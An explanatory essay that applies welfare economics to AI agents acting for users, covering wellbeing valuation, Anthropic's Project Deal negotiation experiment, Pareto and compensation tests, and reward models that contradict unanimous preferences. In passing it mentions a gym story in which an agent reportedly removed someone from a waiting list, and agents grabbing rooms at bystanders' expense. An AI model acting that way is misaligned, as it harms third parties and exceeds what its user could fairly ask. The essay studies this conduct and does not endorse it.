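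HM Treasury sets a monetary value only for life satisfaction. A one-point change for one person for one year is a *WELLBY*, which officials should value at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the low figure comes from the official value of a QALY and the high one from research on how income affects satisfaction. The 2026 *Green Book* still refers officials to the 2021 guidance for the value. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that when an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update the guidance, she cited the 2021 version and announced no new one.

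Researchers find the effect of an event by comparing the answers of people who have been through it with those of similar people who have not, rather than by asking people how much it affected them. In one British estimate in the guidance, unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points. At £13,000 a point, that is a loss of £5,980 a year on top of the lost wages.

The method can give very different values from a survey of what people would pay. HM Treasury compares the two for floods affecting customers of the water company Anglian Water.

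| Type of flood | Value per property from life satisfaction | Value per property from asking people |
|---|---|---|
| Water inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 |

The values from life satisfaction are between 28% and 127% higher than those from the survey. HM Treasury suggests this may be because the life satisfaction values come from customers who had been flooded, whereas the survey asked people about lowering the risk of an imaginary flood. It also warns that something else about the flooded customers may have affected their satisfaction.

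Converting wellbeing points into pounds requires the further assumptions that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 7 to 8 and that a point means the same for everyone. The evaluator must also estimate how long an effect lasts, because people get used to some changes but do not seem to get used to others, such as unemployment.

Life satisfaction is a poor measure of small or brief losses, the kind that agents most often cause. If missing the room lowered Chloe's satisfaction by one point for one day, the loss would be worth £13,000 / 365, or about £36. A three-point drop would be worth £107. But HM Treasury notes that a one-off event will probably affect people's answers only if they are surveyed very soon afterwards, so a survey is unlikely to show which figure is right. A two-second wait would not show up at all. The measure is better suited to lasting harm, such as someone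 losing their job because of an agent's error.

### What people are able to do

The economist Amartya Sen objected to relying on satisfaction or desire to measure welfare, because people who have been deprived for a long time learn to expect little. Someone who always loses rooms to agents may stop looking for them and report being content. Sen proposed looking instead at *capabilities*, which are what a person is really able to do and be, such as staying healthy, moving about freely or taking part in public life.

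This captures a loss that the dollar figures miss. Losing one room hardly changes what Chloe can do, since she can try again another night. But if agents take every room within seconds, she can no longer book one by hand, and adding up $30 for each lost room would not show that. The empowerment score that Yang and colleagues gave to bystanders is similar, because it also measures a person's options.

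Turning capabilities into a number involves choosing which ones to count and how to weight them. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen's work helped inspire, combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Martha Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten central capabilities, while Sen has declined to set a fixed list, arguing that the public should debate what belongs on it. Unused options are also hard to observe. If Chloe did not book a room last month, the records do not show whether she could have.

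### Losing money without noticing

People can lose money to a better agent without feeling they have lost anything. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings. The company recruited 69 people from its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's messaging system without checking with anyone.

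Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to use Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants did not know about this difference, or that only one of the all-Opus markets was real. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods afterwards.

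| Comparison of Opus with Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About two more with Opus |
| Price when the seller's agent used Opus | $2.68 higher for the same item |
| Price when the buyer's agent used Opus | $2.45 lower for the same item |
| Average fairness rating of deals | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |
| Preferred set of deals, among people who had both | 17 preferred their Opus set, 11 their Haiku set |

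The median price was $12, so the effects on price were worth about a fifth of a typical sale. Some differences were much larger. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether its items sold or on what it paid. It also had no significant effect on sale prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for in their interviews.

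The lower price made the bicycle's seller $27 worse off and its buyer $27 better off, so their gains and losses add up to zero. Opus's extra deals could have increased the total gain if they would not otherwise have happened, but Opus could also have won them from other people's agents.

The participants' ratings did not reveal the loss either. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages for the two models were almost identical. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, not a significant difference.

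How much the loss matters depends on what welfare is. If welfare means getting what one wants, the seller is $27 worse off even if they never find out, because they would rather have had $65. If welfare means feeling satisfied, the loss matters only through what the seller could have done with the money.

The evidence for the price gap is stronger than the evidence that people did not notice it. People in the mixed markets were randomly assigned a model, and Anthropic compared prices for the same items. It cautions that the deals themselves were not random, so the price effects may be overstated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. But only 28 people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and their preferences split 17 to 11. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if they had no preference. The split would also be unsurprising if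 three quarters of people in their position preferred the Opus set.

The fairness ratings may also hide complaints. If the scale ran from unfair to buyers at one end to unfair to sellers at the other, the two kinds of unfair deals would cancel out in the average. Participants also ranked their sets of deals after seeing the results of all four markets, and they may have cared more about which items they got than about paying a few dollars more or less.

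None of the Haiku deals were carried out, so nobody had to live with the results. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, using money their employer had given them. People who lost a month's rent to a better negotiator might notice that they had got a bad deal.

The experiment also shows why an agent's purchases are weak evidence of what its user wants. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. An economist who inferred preferences from purchases would conclude that he valued a second snowboard at its price or more. To detect losses like the bicycle seller's, an evaluator should compare what people with different agents paid for the same items, as Anthropic did, rather than rely on user ratings.

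### AI models as raters of harm

An evaluator cannot interview everyone an agent affects, but could instead have an AI model rate how much each person lost. Researchers have compared such ratings with people's own answers and found mixed results.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rate how much harm a wrong answer to each of 15,000 test questions would do. The models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where an error would have the most and least serious consequences. The researchers combined these choices into a harm score for each question. They set the median harm score at 2, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1, and the scores ranged from 0.07 to about 105.

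As a check on the ratings, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of choices for 1,500 of the questions. The rank correlation between the students' ordering and the models' was 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The agreement went beyond broad differences between categories, such as medicine being riskier than trivia. When the researchers shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source 9,999 times, the correlation never reached 0.71.

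A rank correlation compares only the order, but many decisions depend on the size of the harm. Lei and colleagues show that if the penalty is 2 for refusing an answerable question and L for a wrong answer, a model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (L − 2) / (1 + L). If L is 20, it should be at least 86% sure. If raters wrongly put L at 2, it should answer however unsure it is. Raters could understate every large penalty and still rank the questions in the same order as the students.

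The raters also had to imagine an ordinary adult relying on the wrong answer. Harm to anyone else would count only if a rater thought of it. An evaluator who rated bookings this way would think mainly of Ana and could easily leave out Chloe and the site's other users.

Models may be worse at judging harm when they have nothing to compare it with, and an agent about to make a booking usually faces a single decision in isolation. Lei and colleagues told four models to consider the risk of each question before answering. This clearly improved the balance between useful answers and serious errors for two of them, but made little difference for the other two. A simple hint about refusing helped all four.

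Models have also misjudged how satisfied people are with their lives. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, gave four models details such as income, health, work and country for 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models then predicted each person's answer to a question about life satisfaction. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a standard statistical formula. The formula had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to answers from the same survey.

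The models underestimated the differences between countries. After accounting for people's circumstances, actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level. They overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe and underestimated it in Mexico and Colombia. They also gave income the same weight everywhere, although it makes more difference to satisfaction in less developed countries. Their largest errors were for the people who were least satisfied.

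Suppose an agent for an American buyer negotiates a lower price for a rug from a weaver in Ethiopia. A rater with these errors would assume that the weaver was about as satisfied as an American in similar circumstances, and that the lost income mattered no more to the weaver than to that American. It would therefore underestimate the harm. It would be least accurate about any third party who was already unhappy.

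Telling one of the models that satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa reduced the error there but did not remove it. It also changed the model's predictions for other regions. The journal version of the study, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), concludes that such predictions should not replace people's own reports.

The models in that study, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, and a newer one has done better on a different task. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked 2,907 American adults which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves, and gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs. The correlation was 0.22 between two people's choices and 0.33 between a person's choice and the model's, or 0.36 when the model reasoned first. The model therefore predicted a person's choice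 better than another person's choice did.

Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for this, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model picked the story most people preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs. Reasoning did not help with everything. It moved the model's valuations of a longer life and of hardship at work from within 50% of people's valuations to between 50% and 150% off.

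Everyone in the study lived in the United States, so these results do not show that newer models have stopped flattening differences between countries. They also do not show that a model can judge what a particular person would lose. On average, a fifth of people truly preferred the less popular story, and a model that follows the majority gets them wrong. Giving GPT-5.4 a person's age, family situation and attitudes did not meaningfully improve its predictions.

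Effects on counterparties and third parties with unusual needs are therefore the most likely to be measured wrongly. If Chloe used a wheelchair and this was the only room in town she could enter, her loss could be worth far more than $70, enough to make the booking bad overall instead of good. A model that estimated her loss from what most travellers would pay for the room would underestimate it.

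## Why "no one is worse off" rarely settles a case

Chloe's loss could be $30, $90 or much more, depending on how the evaluator measures it. An action passes the Pareto test if someone gains and no one loses, so the evaluator only has to know whether Chloe lost, not how much.

### A test without comparisons between people

The test compares each person only with that same person at the baseline, so an evaluator could measure Ana's welfare in dollars, Ben's by his life satisfaction and Chloe's by what she would choose for herself. An action that passes is also hard to object to. If Ana's agent had found a room that no one else wanted, without slowing the site, she and Ben would have gained and nobody would have had reason to complain.

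But most actions that matter have both winners and losers, and the test can't rank those. Neither Ana getting the room nor Chloe getting it is a Pareto improvement on the other. Economists call an outcome *Pareto efficient* if no available change would be a Pareto improvement on it. If no money can change hands, both outcomes are efficient, and so is one in which a single traveller holds every room in town, as long as she would mind giving any of them up.

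The test also protects the arrangement it starts from, however unfair. In the gym story, if an evaluator uses the altered waiting list as the baseline, restoring the person the agent reportedly removed is not a Pareto improvement, because the agent's user would lose a place. Using the original list as the baseline solves this problem, but it does not help when the injustice predates the agent's actions.

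The test also becomes almost impossible to pass as the number of people grows, if their risks are independent. If each of n people has a chance p of losing, the chance that at least one loses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance each, that is about 1% for ten people, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. If the only risk were instead a crash that hurt all 1,000 people together, the chance that anyone lost would be 0.1%, although the expected number of losers would be the same.

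The verdict also depends on who counts as a stakeholder. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) models an economy in which someone must decide beforehand which AI systems have welfare of their own. An allocation that is efficient under one decision may not be efficient under another. For example, shutting down an idle agent to save its owner money is a Pareto improvement if only people count, but may not be if the agent has welfare and is made worse off.

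### Could the winners repay the losers?

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test, under which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Ana's booking appears to pass easily. She could pay Chloe $30 and the site's other users $10 and still keep $20 of her $60, and Ben would keep his $20. The booking would be a Pareto improvement if she made those payments, but otherwise it is only a potential one. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* notes that the test is therefore also called the *potential Pareto improvement* test.

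Repaying Chloe would be simple if Ana could find her. Repaying a thousand people one cent each involves the same transaction costs as bargaining with them. At five cents a transfer, processing would cost $50, more than the booking's net gain of $40. Schmitz and Zerbe, in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, warn that the cost of actually compensating people can turn a highly desirable project into a highly undesirable one.

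This is a good reason not to insist that Ana pay everyone, but it also makes it unclear whether she "could" repay them. If the evaluator includes the cost of the transfers, she can't, and the booking fails. If the evaluator leaves it out, the booking passes because she could make payments that would be wasteful to make.

Kaldor asked whether the winners would pay enough for the losers to accept the change, while Hicks asked whether the losers would pay enough for the winners to forgo it. The answers can differ. Suppose Chloe would want $90 to give up a room that she would pay only $30 to get. Ana and Ben gain $80 from the booking, less than the $100 that Chloe and the other users would need to accept it, so it fails Kaldor's test. It passes Hicks's test because Chloe and the other users would pay only $40 to prevent it.

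### A change that passes in both directions

In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky showed that the compensation test can approve a change and then approve undoing it. Suppose an agent does the shopping for two flatmates, Eve and Finn. It can buy either two loaves of bread and one cheese, or one loaf and two cheeses. Both flatmates would most like to have one loaf and one cheese. Eve's next choices are two loaves, then one loaf, while Finn's are two cheeses, then one cheese.

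| Order | Eve gets | Finn gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bread order | Two loaves | One cheese |
| Bread order, if Eve gave Finn a loaf | One loaf | One loaf and one cheese |
| Cheese order | One loaf | Two cheeses |
| Cheese order, if Finn gave Eve a cheese | One loaf and one cheese | One cheese |

If the agent switches from the bread order to the cheese order, Eve loses a loaf and Finn gains a cheese. Finn could then give Eve a cheese, which would leave him where he started and give her one of each, her favourite combination. If he kept a slice, both would gain, so the switch passes. But after the switch, switching back passes too. Eve could give Finn a loaf, which would leave her with what she had under the cheese order and give him one of each.

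The reversal happens because nobody actually shares. Each order, if shared well, would be better than the other as the agent actually delivers it. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and undoing it fails. This rules out such contradictions, but comparisons among three or more options can still be circular.

Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Schmitz and Zerbe described reversals as rare, and complained that lawyers and philosophers had used them to discredit cost-benefit analysis. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) argued that if the economy's productive capacity doesn't change, reversals occur only with *inferior goods*, which people buy less of as they get richer. They later published an erratum to that claim, *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*. A single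 hotel booking is unlikely to cause a reversal through its effect on incomes, since $30 barely changes what Chloe can afford, but an agent that allocated housing for a whole city might affect incomes enough to cause one.

Lozada (2021) describes how a change that produces more goods can pass Kaldor's test even if it makes everyone worse off. Suppose Eve can't eat cheese and Finn can't eat bread. The agent buys more of both than usual but delivers all the cheese to Eve and all the bread to Finn, so both go hungry. The change still passes because giving Eve the bread and Finn the cheese would have left both better off than before.

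### Payments that nobody makes

The most common complaint about the compensation test is that the payment is only hypothetical, so the losers are never repaid. Chloe is $30 worse off even if Ana could have covered her loss. In *The Tragic Science* (2022), the economist George DeMartino argues that this way of thinking has let economists overlook the harm their advice does. An economist who recommends a trade deal because the total gain is positive may treat the harm to workers who lose their jobs as settled, although nobody has paid them. DeMartino also argues that money cannot make up for some losses, and for those, the question of whether the winners could compensate the losers has no good answer.

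Hicks defended the test by arguing that if a society adopts every change that passes, the people who lose from one will probably gain from others, and almost everyone will come out ahead in the long run. Suppose Chloe also has an agent, and on each night when rooms are scarce she has an even chance of gaining $60 or losing $30. She gains $15 a night on average, and after 100 such nights, the chance that she is behind overall is less than one in 2,000.

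She comes out ahead as long as she wins more than a third of the time. But if she searches by hand and loses every time, 100 nights cost her $3,000, even though each booking passes the test. The defence therefore depends on whether the same people keep losing. There is some evidence that they might, since people whose agents used the weaker model in Anthropic's Project Deal got worse prices. An evaluator relying on Hicks's argument should check records of many bookings for people who lose repeatedly. If there are any, the argument works only if someone pays them.

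### When everyone agrees and liberty suffers

The problems so far arise because somebody loses. Even when everyone prefers one outcome to another, there can be reasons to hesitate.

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with even a small amount of personal liberty. By liberty he meant that some choices belong to one person whatever others would like, such as whether to have pink or white walls, or whether to sleep on one's back or belly. His best-known case is about two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

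| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he wants even more to corrupt Prude, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen puts it in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009).

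If Prude may decide whether he reads the book, nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. If Lewd may decide whether he reads it, Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. These three judgements form a circle, which Econlib also sets out, so each outcome is worse than one of the others. Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can respect unanimity, give at least two people one private choice each, and avoid such circles for every possible set of preferences.

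One reply is that Prude and Lewd can make a deal, since the right to decide includes the right to trade that decision away. Their agents could agree on it in seconds. But someone would then have to make sure that Prude read the book, which would intrude on the kind of choice that liberty is meant to protect. Another reply is to use the Pareto criterion only when choosing the rules about who decides what, and then to leave people alone when they act within those rules.

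The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. An evaluator can avoid much of it by counting only how an action affects a person's own life. But the evaluator must then ignore some of what people say they want, so people are no longer the only judges of whether they are worse off.

### When people agree for contradictory reasons

Two people can both want a deal because at least one of them is wrong. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that hotel prices will rise next month and Ben is 90% sure that they will fall. Their agents arrange a $100 bet. Ana and Ben each expect to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = $80, so the bet makes both better off by their own estimates. But one will lose what the other wins, so an evaluator who added their estimates and recorded a gain of $160 would be wrong whatever happened to prices.

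The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement *spurious unanimity*. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Some voters want an amendment to pass, others want it to fail, and each group believes more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. Everyone supports requiring a two-thirds majority because each group expects to win under that rule.

The problem goes beyond odd examples. Suppose a planner and the people affected all rank options by expected welfare but use different probabilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in the 1990s showed that a planner who respects every unanimous preference must then follow one person's preferences and ignore the rest. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar impossibility even when the planner can handle people's beliefs more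 flexibly.

Unanimity can mislead even when people agree about the probabilities, so the natural repair of respecting it only in those cases does not always work. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who consider the same range of probabilities possible and still agree on a policy for conflicting reasons. People can even agree on the exact odds because each knows something that the other doesn't. Suppose three horses are racing. One person knows only that the first will lose, and another knows only that the second will. Each thinks the third horse has a 50% chance, so both are indifferent between betting on it and betting on the other two together, even though their combined knowledge makes it certain that the third horse will win. Mongin and Marcus Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*, as *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*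 (2020) explains.

This is a problem for anyone who judges deals between agents by whether both sides accepted them. Each agent relies on what its principal has told it, and may have good reason not to share that information. A better check is to evaluate the deal using a single set of probabilities based on both sides' combined information.

### Gaining in expectation and gaining in fact

Ana and Ben could not both have been right about the bet, but even when everyone's expectations are correct, an action that improves everyone's prospects can be certain to leave someone worse off. Suppose two equally fast agents compete for a room, and the winner gains $60 while the loser ends up $30 worse off than if neither had used an agent. Each user's expected gain before the race is $15, but one of them is certain to lose $30.

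Tests of AI assistants often measure only prospects. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that narrow a list of options from which a person then chooses. It defines *uplift* as an increase in the expected welfare of every type of user. In its example, Alice picks the best of three routes 90% of the time and otherwise confuses it with the second best. If a map app shows her only the best and worst routes, she picks the best one 100% of the time, even though the app ranks the routes differently from her.

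Alice can't lose in that example, but uplift doesn't always rule out losses. The refund agent discussed earlier raised customers' average chance of a refund, yet could have left up to 30% of them worse off. Song and colleagues also find that uplift can conflict with maximising average welfare. The assistant that maximises the average never acts randomly, but in some cases only an assistant that acts with some randomness benefits every type of user.

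A good argument for judging by prospects is that people who do not yet know how things will turn out would all agree to the action. The argument weakens if the evaluator could have known more. If half the people in a group have agents and the other half always lose to them, the average prospect in the group is still +$15. But people with agents can expect to gain $60 and people without them can expect to lose $30, so the second half would not have agreed. This is another reason to compare averages separately for people with and without agents.

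### The argument for keeping the criterion

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the best-known defence of the Pareto criterion in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001). They argued that anyone who gives weight to something other than people's welfare, such as fairness, must sometimes choose an option that makes everyone worse off.

Suppose two identical rooms are free, and Ana and Chloe will each get one. The site can assign them by a fair draw or let the faster agent choose. Everyone's welfare is the same either way, but an evaluator who values fairness for its own sake prefers the draw. Now suppose that letting the faster agent choose costs less to run and leaves each person one cent better off. If the evaluator gives fairness any real weight, they will still pick the draw, even though it leaves everyone a cent worse off.

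The argument works only if a very small change in welfare cannot suddenly overturn a preference for fairness. An evaluator can reject this premise by considering fairness only when people's interests conflict. That evaluator chooses the cheaper method as soon as everyone gains a cent from it, and so never violates the Pareto criterion. Such an abrupt change in ranking is odd but not incoherent.

The argument also shows little about cases like Ana's booking, where some people gain and others lose. Fairness to Chloe can count there without making everyone worse off. Kaplow and Shavell use the simple cases to test principles that people then apply to harder ones, so they would still ask what the appeal to fairness adds. But Sen's example and Ana's bet with Ben suggest that unanimous preferences are not always a sound guide. The criterion is most convincing when people are well informed and the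 choice concerns their own lives.

### Reward models that reverse a unanimous choice

Even in these favourable cases, an AI system trained on people's preferences may not follow preferences they all share. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of responses, then train a *reward model* to predict their choices by giving each response a score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

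Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model can score response B above response A even though every rater preferred A. The proof covers *linear* reward models, which multiply each feature of a response by a fixed weight and add up the results, when they are fitted with the usual Bradley-Terry model or many similar methods. They also designed an alternative rule that respects unanimity, but it assumes that a linear formula could represent each rater's own preferences.

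The failure comes from having to score responses that nobody has rated. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Bradley-Terry model would respect unanimous preferences if every response could have its own score. But a usable reward model has to apply the same weights to all responses, and the weights that best fit most comparisons may give a lower score to a response that everyone prefers.

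Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how this can happen with just one rater when the weights are bounded. In this version of their example, the rater's own score for a response is half its first feature plus all of its second.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Rater's score | Approximate fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
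| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The rater slightly prefers C to B. But A differs greatly from both, almost entirely in the first feature, so the comparisons of A with B and A with C dominate the fit. The best fit puts nearly all of its limited weight on the first feature and scores C below B. With several raters, no explicit limit on the weights is needed, because the raters' disagreements penalise large weights.

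A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fitted model can still contradict unanimous preferences when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or when it comes from a simple neural network of fixed width with limits on its weights. They also show that a fitted linear model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between responses evenly, all the differences are the same size, and at least two raters have different preferences. Covering the directions evenly is not enough on its own. Developers can rescale the differences to the same size fairly easily, but covering every direction evenly may require them to reweight the data or collect more.

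Reversals occur in real data, though not often. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses rankings from an experiment in which people in groups of five each ranked four AI-written statements on a political or social question. A standard linear model reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five agreed. The paper's own method, which penalises each such reversal, reversed 0.44%. For pairs on which only a majority agreed, the figures were 22.71% and 1.72%. Both methods were scored on the comparisons used to fit them, so error rates for new statements could be higher.

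With more raters, there are fewer pairs of responses on which everyone agrees, and so fewer unanimous preferences for a model to violate. For the same reason, an action that affects a large group almost always leaves someone worse off. A developer can still limit how badly the model serves any one person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between AI responses, and compared several ways of combining them into one model. Pooling everyone's ratings and maximising average welfare each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random.

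Wojtowicz and colleagues then added a floor, so that nobody could do worse than under random choice. This is always possible, since random choice itself meets the requirement. The floor gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. It protected everyone, by the researchers' estimates of what people wanted, but it lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it further. Most of that loss came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

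## Comparing welfare between people

Wojtowicz and colleagues had to put everyone's preferences on one scale to find that their floor lowered average welfare. A person's own choices do not show how to put their preferences on the same scale as other people's.

Suppose a hotel has one good room and one poor one. Under the first option, Ana gets the good room and Chloe the poor one, and under the second they swap. Each woman scores both options on her own scale.

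| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 2 |
| Chloe | 3 | 5 |
| Sum | 9 | 7 |
| Chloe, with her scores tripled | 9 | 15 |
| Sum, using the tripled scores | 15 | 17 |

Tripling Chloe's scores from 3 and 5 to 9 and 15 reverses the verdict without changing anything about Chloe. She still prefers the second option, and if she picks gambles by their expected score, she picks the same ones. We therefore can't tell from her choices which pair of scores to use.

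### Robbins's doubt

In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins persuaded many of his colleagues that comparisons of welfare between people lie outside science. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted 1997), he retold a story about an Indian official who explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that it could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could think of no observation that would prove the man wrong.

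Some economists of the Austrian school, such as Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard, went further and wanted to ban comparisons from welfare economics. They held that nobody can legitimately say that a dollar gives more utility to a poor man than to Jeff Bezos. Mises Wire points out that Robbins did not call comparisons meaningless, although readers often attribute the Austrian view to him too. When he thought about policy, he treated people as equally capable of satisfaction, and he regarded this as an assumption rather than a finding. He also called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

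Others think Robbins conceded too much. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* makes a commonsense case for such comparisons. A parent with one painkiller left gives it to the child with a broken arm rather than the one with a grazed knee. The parent is comparing two people's pain, and is almost certainly right. But this kind of evidence works best when the difference is large, so it would not help much in comparing Ana's four points with Chloe's two.

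### What follows from refusing to compare

Sen (1999) credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with giving social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, its modern form. In 1951 Arrow decided to use only each person's ranking of the options and to make no comparisons between people. He then proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

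- It gives a complete and consistent ranking, whatever people's preferences are.
- It ranks one option above another if everyone prefers it.
- It ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two.
- It does not let one person's preferences always prevail.

Sen showed in 1970 that scores do not help if the evaluator still refuses to compare them between people. The method must then give the same result however anyone stretches or shifts Chloe's scale. Stretching and shifting can turn her scores of 3 and 5 into any two numbers in the same order. So if Ana wins here, she wins whenever she and Chloe disagree about these options, even when she gains almost nothing and Chloe loses a great deal. If there is a third option, the other conditions imply that Ana wins their disagreements about every pair.

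Declaring a tie whenever people disagree doesn't work either. Suppose Ana ranks A above B above C, while Chloe ranks C above A above B. They disagree about A and C, and about B and C, so both pairs tie. A and B must then be equally good, even though both women prefer A to B.

Refusing to compare welfare between people makes it impossible to draw any interesting conclusions about inequality, according to the Nobel Prize's 1998 *Award ceremony speech* for Sen. An evaluator who refused could not even say that Chloe is worse off than Ana.

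Philosophers and economists still debate whether comparing welfare between people is the only way to avoid Arrow's result. The *Borda count*, a voting method that gives an option more points the higher each person ranks it, avoids the result by violating the third condition, that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, 15 people rank four options, and option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. If one person reorders some options while still preferring x to z, x wins by 52 to 51.

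The Borda count also gives a step in one person's ranking the same weight as a step in anyone else's, which looks like an implicit interpersonal comparison. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) concludes that the claim that such comparisons are necessary is false if read narrowly, but that a revised version holds.

### Partial comparisons

Welfare can be partly comparable between people. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that economists had concentrated on the extremes of full comparability and none, although many everyday judgements fall between them. In one of his examples, people can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even without an exact scale for anyone's welfare.

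The same reasoning works for the two rooms. The first option is worth four more points to Ana and two fewer to Chloe. If one of Chloe's points is worth k of Ana's, the first option is better when 2k is less than 4, which means k is less than 2. The original scores correspond to k = 1 and the tripled scores to k = 3. An evaluator who is confident only that k is between 0.5 and 1.5 can still choose the first option. But an evaluator who thinks k could be anywhere from 1 to 3 can't choose, and should report that.

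For Ana's booking, suppose a dollar matters k times as much to Chloe as to everyone else. The sum is then 60 + 20 − 10 − 30k, which is positive when k is below about 2.3, so people who disagree about the value of k may still agree about the booking.

### Levels and differences

Comparisons of welfare between people can be about *levels*, as in "Chloe is worse off than Ana", or *differences*, as in "Chloe lost more than Ana gained". Either statement can be true without the other. Different rules for judging outcomes require different comparisons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists which ones each rule requires.

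| Rule | What it ranks outcomes by | What the evaluator must be able to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Total welfare | Differences between people |
| Maximin | Welfare of the worst-off person | Levels between people |
| Head count | Number of people below a line | Each person's welfare with a fixed zero |
| Prioritarian | A total that gives extra weight to the worse off | Levels and differences, with a shared zero |

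This matters because subtracting two points from both of Chloe's scores changes which option maximin selects, from the first to the second. The first option still has the higher total, now 7 to 5, because the differences between the options have not changed. But its lowest score falls from 3 to 1, while the second option's lowest score stays at 2.

The fraction harmed is the share of people who end up below their own baseline. Estimating it means comparing each person only with that baseline, so an evaluator doesn't have to decide whether one customer's lost refund is worse than another's.

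The difficulty of comparing welfare between people depends on what welfare is. If it is a feeling, each person has direct access only to their own. If it consists of health, resources or the ability to do things, an evaluator can observe much of it.

### Imagining being someone else

In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi proposed judging outcomes as if one had an equal chance of being any of the people affected. An observer with an equal chance of being Ana or Chloe would average their scores, giving 4.5 for the first option and 3.5 for the second. The observer has to imagine having each woman's tastes as well as her room. Otherwise, an observer who dislikes the sea would see no loss in giving Chloe a room without a sea view.

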